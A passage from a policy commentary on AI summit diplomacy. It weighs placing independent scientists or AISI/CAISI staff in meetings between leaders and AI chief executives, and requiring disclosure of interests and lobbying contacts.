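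Independent scientists in the room would help leaders notice misleading claims as they are made, which minutes cannot do. Governments already have an example to follow in the International AI Safety Report, which they commissioned at Bletchley and which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. But an academic who has never used an unreleased model cannot contradict the person who built it. Staff from UK AISI or CAISI would be more useful because they may have tested the model, though they depend on the companies for access and might hesitate to embarrass one in front of a prime minister.

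Disclosure of interests would reveal least about the chief executives, because everyone at Evian knew that Altman and Amodei had products to sell. It would reveal more about people whose interests are unclear, such as a former official with investments who phones the president the night before a signing. European commissioners must already publish their meetings with lobbyists, and British ministers publish lists of the outside organisations they meet. Neither practice would necessarily reveal private calls like the ones Trump took in May, which probably changed more than anything the executives said at Evian.
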